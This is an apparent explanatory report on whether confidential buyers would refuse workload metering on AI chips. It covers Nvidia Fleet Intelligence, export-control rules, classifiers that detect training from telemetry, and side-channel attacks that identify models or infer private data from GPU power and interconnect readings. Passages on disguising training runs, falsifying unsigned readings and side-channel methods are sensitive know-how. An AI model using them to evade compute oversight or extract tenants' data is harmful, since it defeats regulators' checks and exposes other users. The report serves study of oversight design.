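# Confidentiality objections to workload metering on AI accelerators

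## Workload metering and the argument that confidential buyers would refuse it

Workload metering means measuring properties of a chip's computation, such as its amount, type or timing. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have AI chips take these measurements and report them to the chip's vendor or a regulator, so that an outside party could check how organisations use large computing systems. A common objection is that banks, healthcare firms, defence contractors and other holders of sensitive data would refuse to buy chips that report on their work. No published survey or trial appears to have tested this claim directly with these buyers. There is evidence about how they have treated similar technology, which should be weighed differently from predictions by people with a stake in the outcome.

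### The hardware involved

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers train the largest models for weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of accelerators joined by fast links. Some organisations own their accelerators and others rent them from a cloud provider, which affects who can see the measurements.

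Telemetry is the measurements a machine collects about its own operation, such as power draw, memory use and errors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, reports that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. Engineers built these counters for debugging, not to withstand an owner who wants to falsify the readings.

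Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the firmware (low-level code that controls a chip) or software it runs. On the H100, the signature depends on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. Someone who checks the signature can learn that a genuine chip is running the expected firmware, which is different from learning what the chip is computing.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. A bank that rents a cloud server could process customer records inside a TEE without having to trust the cloud company's staff. Governance researchers are interested in TEEs because they might let a developer prove something about a computation to a regulator while keeping the rest hidden.

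### What counts as metering

Metering is one of several hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into AI hardware to verify or enforce a rule about its use. Public debate often conflates these mechanisms, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats them separately.

A location check estimates where a chip is. In the version CNAS describes, the chip exchanges a short signal with servers in known places, and the delay gives its maximum distance from each server. The check does not reveal what the chip is computing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, treats this kind of check as a tool against smuggling. Remote disablement lets an outside party slow a chip down or switch it off. A buyer might greatly fear losing control of a machine this way,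 but a chip with an off-switch need not reveal anything about its owner's data.

One proposal, offline licensing, combines a meter with a switch. A chip needs a licence to run, uses the licence up as it performs operations, and throttles or stops when the allowance is gone. The running count can stay on the chip, but whoever issues the licences would still know how much computation each customer requested.

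### Four levels of metering

Metering proposals vary widely in how much they would record, so an objection to one may not apply to another. Four levels of recording cover most of the range.

**Total compute used** is a single quantity, typically the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computation) over a period or a training run. Chip-hours, the number of accelerators multiplied by the time they ran, are a rough substitute. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for them to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

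Metering can report the type of workload, labeling it as training a model, running a finished model to get answers (inference), or something else, such as a climate simulation. Software can infer the label from power use, network traffic and how busy the chip's cores and memory are. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They achieved this under cooperative conditions, and nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on users who disguise their workloads.

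**Time series of measurements.** A meter can also record readings one after another, which preserves the rhythm of the work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) separates the two kinds of information neatly. For estimating total computation, its analysis found, a detailed power trace adds nothing to the total energy used. But the trace also carries the cadence of the workload and the regular beat of training steps, which could help show what kind of computation ran. Researchers are collecting such traces at very fine resolution: *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) lists a dataset of five-second power recordings from an Nvidia H200, covering seventeen AI models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. (A side channel is a physical or timing trace from which someone can infer hidden information.)

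At this level, the system keeps **records of the code or data processed**. These may be a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), a list of the training data, or a hash of either. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Someone can use it later to confirm that a file is the original, but cannot read the file's contents from it.

The same measurement can be harmless in one party's hands and sensitive in another's. The table sets out who could receive each kind.

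| Level | Owner or user | Cloud provider | Vendor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Has it from job logs and counters | Has chip-hours for rented machines | Only if the chip or its software reports outward | A total, or notice that a run passed a threshold |
| Type of workload | Knows it already | Can infer it from power and network use | Only with outward reporting | A label such as "training" |
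| Time series | Can collect it from its own machines | Can collect some of it for machines it runs | Through monitoring software that sends readings to the vendor | Raw readings, or a summary of them |
| Code or data records | Holds the originals | Possibly, unless the customer uses a TEE | Only if firmware copies them outward | Hashes, or supervised access to the originals |

### Why governance researchers want it

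Much of this work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit started from the premise that training beneficial and dangerous models requires the same hardware, and that at most the code and data differ. A government that cannot tell the two apart may restrict both, and Shavit saw signs of this in the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips. He took nuclear inspection as his precedent. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep to their commitments.

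In Shavit's design, firmware on each accelerator interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory to storage that the owner controls. The firmware computes a hash of the copy and either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspecting government trusts. The owner keeps a "training transcript" for each model, containing the data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes, and require the owner to produce a transcript that accounts for them.

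The number of inspections needed depends on *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of a forbidden run. This equals the share of the owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Inspecting *s* chips misses the run with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. Shavit assumed that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, he calculated that about 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 FLOPs within a month. The logging could therefore be sparse, but the snapshots would be about as sensitive as anything an AI developer owns.

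Shavit anticipated the confidentiality objection. The inspectors would at first receive only hashes. To check a transcript, both sides would use a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The owner would load the real data there, and the cluster would rerun short segments of the training. The inspectors would learn whether the results matched and whether the run obeyed the rules, without seeing the data. At secure sites that cannot send anything out, the hashes could stay on the chip until an inspection.

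Shavit left a provably secure and efficient transcript check to future research. He also saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish neural-network training from other heavy computation, so some accelerators would have to be exempt, with governments pressing owners to enrol more of them over time. He compared the scheme to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. That comparison fits a company already subject to a rule much better than a hospital group that decides against a metered chip and buys something else.

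Later work has mostly tried to collect less information. CNAS argued for hardware that reports the quantity of computation or the type of training data without exposing the data or code. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tries to detect training from telemetry alone, on the reasoning that governments are more likely to adopt methods that protect the privacy of law-abiding parties. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the separate problem that current GPUs expose little telemetry an outsider can trust. It explores test computations whose speed and memory behaviour indicate how busy a chip is. Supporters of metering generally accept that confidentiality matters, but they disagree with sceptics about whether a design can protect it well enough.

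### How mature the technology is

Ansari sorted twenty governance mechanisms into four grades, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and put on-chip compute metering in the third, "requires R&D", which covers technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

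There are three broad ways to build the meter. The first spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each counting down an allowance. A published design needs fewer than 40,000 transistors per circuit, so 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, though Ansari doubts that the design leaves enough room for defences against physical attack. The second puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything entering and leaving the accelerator. The third and cheapest adapts the counters that accelerators already have, and Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined cheat.

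Metering through a cloud provider is much more developed. Ansari rates the use of billing records and other cloud metadata as deployable now, and rates workload classification the same where the customer is not trying to evade it. Neither the records nor the rating applies to machines on a company's own premises. A supplier that rents accelerators to a bank therefore already measures a good deal of the bank's use, while a defence contractor with its own server room may not be metered at all. The grades come from a review of published literature that took the more cautious reading where sources disagreed, so chip companies could have more advanced unpublished work.

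### Whether any law requires it

No law in force in early December 2026 appears to require accelerators to meter their workloads. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs pose systemic risk, and places extra duties on their developers. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and large computing clusters, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing agreements. Ansari found that all three approaches depended on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

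More recent American measures concern who gets the chips and where they end up. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply more than a set amount of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). That threshold applies to the capacity a data centre supplies, not to how customers use it. The Chip Security Act, still awaiting passage as part of the annual defence bill, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported accelerators (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia plans to make neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This requirement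 is a vendor's condition, not a legal duty.

The claim that confidential buyers would refuse metered chips is a forecast about a product that does not yet exist in the form its advocates want.

### The argument for refusal

Opponents of government-mandated chip features often point to the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in back door for US officials. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* recalls that only one commercial phone ever included it. CNAS cites the same chip as an example of bad design to avoid. The precedent is suggestive, but Clipper gave officials access to the content of private communications, and most metering proposals would collect far less. To carry the objection over to accelerators takes a fuller argument, which has four premises:

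1. Metering discloses something sensitive. The measurements, alone or combined with other information, let the recipient learn something that the buyer wants to keep secret.
2. Law, contract or self-interest makes that disclosure unacceptable. A statute may forbid it, a customer agreement may rule it out, or the buyer may judge the commercial or security risk too high.
3. Local verification does not cure the problem. Even if the machine checks the rule on site and releases only a verdict, such as "rule met" or "rule not met", the buyer still objects.
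4. The buyer has a better permitted option. This could be another vendor's chip, an older model, an exemption, or doing without. If every accelerator on the legal market has a meter, a buyer who dislikes metering may complain and then purchase one anyway.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and each could hold for some buyers and some measurements but not others. For example, disclosing a retail bank's yearly compute total is very different from disclosing a weapons laboratory's second-by-second power trace. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with what accelerators and cloud providers already report.

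## What accelerators and cloud providers already report

Those who refuse metering argue that it discloses something sensitive. This claim can be examined against a working product, because some accelerators already send measurements to their manufacturer. Nvidia Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service that helps operators of data-centre GPUs find faulty, overheating or idle machines. Nvidia reported on 30 November 2026 that it covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The service does not check any rule about AI training, but it is outbound reporting, meaning that measurements leave the owner's control. Nvidia now plans to make some cloud companies use it.

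### How data moves through Fleet Intelligence

The system consists of a program called the agent, which the customer installs on each server, and a service that Nvidia hosts. An administrator enrols a server by giving the agent a token from the customer's account. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent exchanges this token for credentials and stores the addresses it will send data to.

The agent then finds the components it can monitor, collects readings, checks whether each component is healthy, and makes the results available to the owner's monitoring tools. On an enrolled server, it also sends the results to Nvidia over an encrypted connection. By default, it does this once a minute, and each transmission covers the previous minute. Operators can set the interval from one second to 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page. Even the default produces a time series, though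 it is coarser than the five-second power recordings that governance researchers have collected from an H200.

Nvidia's service shows the readings on a dashboard. The customer can see power, memory use and utilisation (how busy the chips are) across all its machines, or open graphs for a single server. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Settings* page. At one reading a minute, 365 days of data contains up to 525,600 readings of each measurement.

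Nvidia also uses some of the information itself. In the post announcing the service's general release, Nvidia said it would continuously gather anonymous signals and other metadata about faults across all installations to improve models that predict hardware failures. The company published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it. Customers can also write a sample of the agent's output to a file to see what data would leave their site.

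### Which readings describe use

Nvidia's documentation lists 23 components that the agent can monitor. Their names and functions allow a rough division into hardware health and use, though the documentation does not sort them this way.

| Group | What the agent monitors | Health or use |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Error codes from GPUs and the switches between them; records stored on the GPU board | Health |
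| Configuration | Operating system, software libraries, and whether the GPU driver stays loaded between jobs | Health |
| Physical state | Temperature, power draw, clock speed | Both |
| Activity | GPU utilisation, GPU memory, profiling counters | Mainly use |
| Connections | Links between GPUs, links to the rest of the server, InfiniBand and Ethernet networks, and the software that moves data between GPUs | Both |
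| Host server | Processors, memory, disk | Both |

The agent also records machine information, including the GPU configuration, driver and operating-system versions, network interfaces and a unique machine identifier. The notes to an April 2026 version list containers, the packages in which operators often run applications, among the things monitored (Nvidia, 2026), but the component list on the configuration page omits them.

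None of these categories covers prompts, files, code or model weights. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data and cannot change the server's settings. Installing it requires administrator rights, which a cautious security team would want to review.

Many of the readings can indicate both hardware faults and how heavily the chip is used. Power draw, for example, can expose a failing component, but it also rises when the chip works harder. The profiling counters are closer to pure measurements of use, since such counters show how busy particular parts of the chip are. The configuration page gives only the profiling component's name, not the individual counters that the agent exports under it.

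Customers can separately switch off the export of metrics, events, machine information and health checks, or exclude a single component. Nvidia's worked example excludes the profiling counters. A hospital could therefore report GPU errors and temperatures while withholding the readings that most directly describe its work.

### The signed integrity check

Once a day by default, the agent runs a separate check that each GPU is genuine and unmodified. It requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs using certificates on the device that trace back to Nvidia. The agent then sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.

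That service fetches reference values, which Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware and stores in a separate service. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls these the "golden" measurements. The attestation service returns a pass to Fleet Intelligence if the evidence matches them and a fail if it doesn't. The customer sees the result on its dashboard and can include it in a report.

Nvidia does not describe an equivalent signature for the utilisation and power readings, so an owner who controls the server might be able to alter them before they leave the server. This would matter a great deal to a regulator but matters little for maintenance, because an operator has no reason to falsify its own readings about an overheating chip.

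The check also works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from Hopper chips without the signed check, even though the H100 can produce attestations.

### Buyers who need confidential-computing mode

In confidential-computing mode, an accelerator works as part of a trusted execution environment (TEE) and protects data while processing it. A bank that rents machines might insist on this. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page, the agent's attestation is limited to systems with this mode turned off.

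The bank could still check its chips using Nvidia's separate attestation software, which supports confidential computing and runs inside a confidential virtual machine (a rented machine whose memory the host's operator cannot read). But the result would not arrive through Fleet Intelligence. The restriction applies to attestation, and it is unclear from this whether the agent can collect its ordinary telemetry in confidential-computing mode.

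Nvidia wants cloud companies outside the United States to verify their chips through Fleet Intelligence, but some of those companies' most security-conscious customers may want a mode in which the agent's signed check does not work. Nvidia could accept the separate attestation instead, or extend the agent to work in that mode. Its November announcement discusses Fleet Intelligence only briefly and does not cover this case.

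### Collecting readings without sending them

An owner can run the agent without sending anything to Nvidia. In offline mode, the agent shuts down its local web interface and writes readings to files in a folder the owner chooses. The owner must also set how long collection lasts, and Nvidia's example runs for five minutes. Nvidia offers this mode for environments without network access, which would include air-gapped sites. An owner who wants continuous monitoring can instead leave the server unenrolled and send the readings to its own tools. Nvidia's *Architecture* page lists remote export as optional.

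Offline mode suits a defence contractor that wants to diagnose its own machines, but it is less useful for proving anything to an outsider. The signed check relies on Nvidia's remote service, so an isolated server cannot complete it the way Nvidia describes. The owner could carry the files of readings out by hand, but the recipient would have to trust that nobody had edited them.

### From optional tool to condition of supply

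In December 2025, Nvidia first presented the software as an "optional service" with an agent that customers could install. It also stated that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. The service was free for GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants (customers who rent machines).

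The first reported condition came in early November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. It said the purpose was to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

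The chips did not change over these twelve months. The agent is still software that someone has to install, which is consistent with Nvidia's statement about hardware tracking. The pressure to install it now comes from Nvidia's control over supply, and at least one Nvidia partner told Martin that it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval. The coverage figure of 100,000 GPUs is not broken down by type of customer, so it does not show how many banks or hospitals had enrolled while enrollment was voluntary.

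### The remote-access rule

Nvidia's announcement came less than two weeks after BIS closed a gap in its export controls. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but they could rent them abroad. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

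Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has roughly 15,800 points, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Operators must add together the totals for data centres that they network to work as one. Those already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Faisal. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting conditions.

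According to its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership. For cloud tenants, this mainly means more questions about who they are. The summary does not mention telemetry, and a provider could comply with most of the rule using contracts, company records and the amount of capacity each customer rents.

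One exception does depend on how the customer uses the chips. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. A provider relying on this exception would need some reason to believe that its customer was running such a system. A signed declaration might be enough, but workload measurements would be stronger evidence, so a rule about customers could lead to interest in their workloads.

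### What Nvidia has not explained

Nvidia devoted two sentences of its announcement to the requirement and how many GPUs the tool covers. Several points that would matter to a confidential buyer remain unclear:

- **Start date.** Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave none.
- **Which readings are compulsory.** The stated purpose is identity and location, neither of which requires utilisation data. Nvidia has not said whether a neocloud may comply with the other readings switched off.
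- **Retention.** Customers can currently choose how long the service keeps data. A requirement designed to support audits might need a fixed minimum.
- **Access by authorities.** Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the records feed BIS audits. Nvidia's own wording is narrower and could mean only that a neocloud produces a report when BIS asks for one.
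- **Notice to tenants.** The announcement does not say whether a neocloud must tell its customers that the agent is running on machines they rent.

It is unclear how the tool establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a method based on server telemetry and communication delays, but the location field in Nvidia's user documentation is a "compute zone", a label that the customer assigns. The label helps an honest operator organise its machines, but a smuggler could assign a false one, so the neocloud requirement presumably involves something more.

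### What a cloud provider can see without reading the data

Tenants disclose information about their work whether or not Fleet Intelligence is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) studied how cloud companies could help governments oversee AI. It concluded that providers already have most of the non-confidential information needed to establish a customer's type of workload, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computation it used.

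A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer used largely from the bill. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second at the precision common in AI training, so the theoretical maximum for the month is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs. Real training jobs achieve only part of this. At 40% of the maximum, the total would be about 10^24 FLOPs, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Data on how busy the chips were would narrow this estimate.

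Billing records alone are not enough to judge the type of workload, but the provider also has to measure power and network traffic to run the data centre. A provider that manages the operating system can also read the chips' own counters, though a tenant that rents a whole server and installs its own software can keep the provider from reading them.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the contents of memory, but the provider still knows who rented the machine, how many accelerators it had, and when the rental started and stopped. Heim and colleagues call such information non-confidential because the provider can obtain it without looking at code or data. A customer might still regard the size and timing of its AI work as secret.

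### Owners, cloud tenants and neocloud tenants compared

The same bank could therefore expose very different amounts of information depending on where it runs a job.

| Arrangement | Cloud provider sees | Nvidia sees | US authorities see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank owns the accelerators and does not enrol them | No provider involved | Nothing through Fleet Intelligence | Nothing through Fleet Intelligence |
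| Bank owns the accelerators and enrols them | No provider involved | Whatever readings the bank chooses to export, plus the integrity result on newer chips | No routine access that Nvidia has described |
| Bank rents from a large cloud company | Identity, chip-hours, power and network traffic; chip counters on managed machines | Readings only if the bank or the provider enrols the machines | Records they can require from the provider |
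| Bank rents from a neocloud outside the US | The same, plus the readings from any agent the neocloud runs | Chip identity and location, and possibly readings of use | Chip identity and location during audits; customer details in licence applications |

The owner has the most control because it decides whether to install the agent and which readings to send, and it can stop the exports by removing the server's enrolment. A tenant can have similar control if it installs the agent itself. According to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* page, customers have been able to share their readings with their cloud provider since version 1.3.0 of the service, to speed up technical support. Here the tenant holds the account and chooses whether to give the provider access.

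A neocloud would hold the account for its tenants and choose the settings within whatever limits Nvidia imposes, and the tenants might have no say. If a tenant rents whole servers and controls the operating system, the neocloud would need the tenant's cooperation to keep the agent running. That would make the arrangement harder to run, but the tenant would at least know about the agent.

Nvidia may learn who the tenant is by other means. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment on that report. If the report is right and a neocloud reserves particular servers for one customer, Nvidia could in principle match that customer's name to minute-by-minute readings from those servers.

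## What workload measurements reveal about a business

Linking a customer's name to readings from its servers matters only if the readings reveal something the customer wants to keep secret. Security researchers have used similar readings to work out which software a chip was running and, in a few cases, something about the data. Supporters of metering usually reply that the readings leave out the customer's data, which can be true even if the readings reveal information about it.

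### Content, metadata and aggregates

Content is the material that a computation works on or produces, such as customer records, prompts, code and model weights. Metadata describes how the computation ran, including when a job started, how long it took and how much memory it used. An aggregate combines many of these facts into one figure, such as the FLOPs a company used in a month. In metering proposals, compute totals are aggregates, workload labels and time series are metadata, and copies of weights or training data are content.

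Metadata can reveal content because the content partly determines how the chip behaves. A larger model fills more memory, a longer prompt takes longer to process, and a training job repeats the same cycle of operations thousands of times. Someone who knows these relationships can use the chip's behaviour to infer what it is running.

Power readings can reveal only a limited amount of information. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so a reading in whole watts has roughly 700 possible values, or just under 10 bits of information. Even with twice as many bits per reading, nine readings a second would hold fewer than 200 bits, while the chip's memory moves trillions of bytes in the same second. Nobody could rebuild a bank's customer records from such a signal. But an observer who already has a short list of possible answers can learn a lot from a coarse measurement, since picking one model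 from a list of eight takes only three bits.

### Detecting training from ordinary telemetry

The best evidence for metering workloads without seeing their content comes from Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari's June 2026 paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's standard monitoring library, NVML, provides on every recent Nvidia GPU: how busy the processor and memory are, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server.

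The corpus covers 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre accelerator. Training accounted for 867 runs (about half deliberately disguised) and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle machines.

The researchers cut each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power, how much power varied, and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it labelled 3.06% of non-training samples as training, an error that could lead to an inquiry into an innocent buyer.

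The method works because training and inference make different physical demands. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For the same amount of text, training needs roughly three times as much computation as inference. The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy separates training from inference by the shape and rhythm of the readings, and ignores absolute levels of power and memory.

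The classifier also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the remaining one, accuracy was at least 99.8%, whichever model was left out. A vendor with readings from many customers could build one classifier and apply it to a customer whose machines the vendor had never studied.

The tests are weaker evidence about the buyers in this debate. The runs used at most eight GPUs in one server, and the workloads left out predictive analytics, data-processing pipelines and inference for many users at once. Banks and hospitals do a lot of this work. The classifier might handle it well, but the 98.2% figure from laboratory runs is not an estimate of its accuracy on a bank's fraud-detection system.

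### Measuring the power cable instead

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp asked whether an inspector could do without the chip's own readings. For the five-second H200 recordings, they clamped a current probe around the GPU's power cable and took ten million samples a second. They collected 930 traces from AI models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three forms of training.

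A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored about 55%. Training stood out mainly because updating the model's weights is quieter than the computation around it. Accuracy fell only to about 95% when the sampling rate was cut by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 samples a second.

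The recordings were cleaner than a working data centre would produce. Each workload ran in a continuous loop. The inference jobs processed blocks of text without generating replies, and the non-AI jobs were mostly single operations such as sorting or multiplying matrices. Gargiulo and Kulp used only one GPU, so nobody knows yet how well the classifier works on others.

The probe raises a different concern for a buyer than telemetry does, because the buyer cannot switch the probe off in software, but installing it requires physical access to the power cable. A hospital with its own server room controls that access, while a tenant in somebody else's data centre has to rely on the operator.

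### What the claim of privacy covers

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving". They argue that a monitor can detect whether a GPU is training a model without access to weights, training data, settings or application logic. This would avoid many of the legal and practical objections to a cloud company inspecting its customers' proprietary information. The claim is accurate as a description of what the monitor reads.

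The researchers built a classifier to answer one question from the readings, and it succeeded. They did not test what else a recipient could learn from the same readings, such as the identity of the customer's model, its number of users or a change in its business. A bank's lawyers would want to know whether the readings could reveal these things too, especially if the recipient stored them for a year.

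The label assigned to a workload, such as "training", can also be confidential. If a company is secretly developing its own AI model, a report that its GPUs spent three weeks on training reveals the project. A more accurate classifier makes that report stronger evidence.

Four of the nine readings are power, temperature and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the server. Security researchers have used each of these kinds of reading in attacks.

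### Identifying a model from power and temperature

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to identify transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from a GPU's power and temperature. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which compute how the parts of an input relate to one another. The numbers of layers and heads are among the model's hyperparameters, which its developers choose.

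In one scenario, a cloud company has partitioned a GPU among several customers. Each customer has separate memory and computing units, but the power and temperature sensors cover the whole chip. An attacker with an ordinary user account in one partition can read these sensors with a standard command and pick up traces of a victim's work in another.

The researchers ran each model continuously for 120 seconds on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, and took readings seven times a second. They collected 100 recordings for each model, trained a neural network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The network named the right family 89% of the time on average for eight public language models from four families. Within the two families that had more than one model, it identified the number of heads or layers every time. For eight image models, it named the right family about 85% of the time. Running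 a large matrix multiplication alongside the language models barely changed the result.

An attacker who infers a model's architecture could use it to build a substitute. Chaudhuri and colleagues inferred the number of layers and attention heads in a translation model and used them to build a substitute whose output closely resembled the original's. They also built substitutes for two image models and used them to design misleading images, which fooled the originals about 93% of the time.

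The classifier had an easy test in one respect, since it chose from a short list and had been trained on recordings of every model on it. Two of the four language families contained only one model each. The GPU also started each recording at the same temperature. The results do not show that an observer could describe an unfamiliar model that a bank had designed for itself. Many businesses use public models, however, and for them a short list of candidates is realistic.

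### Inferring private information from power

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) went beyond identifying a model to learning about the people whose data it processes. It studied language models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called the recurrent state, and carry it forward to later requests. If a patient told a medical assistant something private and then asked about opening hours, the state would still contain traces of the private part while the model answered the harmless question.

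Their GPU experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks ("experts") and activates only a few of them for each piece of text. The attack works as follows:

1. A person's earlier messages shape the recurrent state, and the state influences which experts the model picks, even when the new request contains only public text.
2. The attacker has the service process the person's session together with 15 copies of a public reference session. Wherever the person's session needs experts that the copies do not, the GPU has extra work.
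3. The extra work makes the batch finish later, so the GPU's power falls later. Many repetitions stretch the delay to about a second.
4. The attacker compares that delay with a control batch, repeats the process with three more reference sessions, and uses the four results to estimate the person's age.

The victim's model ran in one partition of an Nvidia A100, and an unprivileged account read the power draw of the whole GPU every 20 milliseconds. Age estimates from these readings were off by an average of 7.78 years for 60 people whom the system had not seen, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age. In a more realistic version, where one ordinary account both sent the requests and read the power, the average error was 9.64 years, less than two years better than guessing the median.

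The "people" were synthetic authors from a research dataset. The attack worked only if the service let the attacker send repeated requests to the victim's session. The attacker also had to calibrate the method on other sessions, and in the first experiment the measurements took more than five minutes per person. A chip vendor that only receives power readings from a hospital would not normally be able to send requests to patients' sessions, so it could not run this attack.

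Fu and colleagues ran a second experiment on a small programmable circuit rather than a GPU. Using a probe on the circuit and 40 million samples a second, they identified which of four private conditions a person had mentioned for 51 of 64 people, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. The attack requires physical access to the hardware, so the result is weak evidence about telemetry. But it shows that the numbers inside a computation can affect power use even when the sequence of operations stays the same.

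### Traffic between chips

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) used the counters that record traffic on NVLink, the fast links between Nvidia's GPUs, to identify which of 18 applications another user was running. Its best F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 97.78%.

Another experiment tested whether traffic depended on the data. A victim used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw one of 50 characters, and the attacker identified the character from the counters, which contained no part of the image, with an F1 score of 91.56%. The score stayed above 88% when attacker and victim used separate virtual machines on Google's cloud.

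Zhang and colleagues used the P100 and V100, which are several generations old. Nvidia has since released a driver update that can block ordinary users from reading the counters, although a tenant that controls its own virtual machine can install an older driver. The finding is still relevant to current monitoring because Fleet Intelligence covers links between GPUs, among other components.

Fu and colleagues describe two related attacks. Veiled Pathways identified a victim's language model from traffic between the GPU and the server, using NVML readings taken in a different partition. PLATYPUS recovered encryption keys from ordinary processors, using power readings that any user could access. After the researchers disclosed PLATYPUS, Linux developers treated those routine readings as a security risk and restricted access to them.

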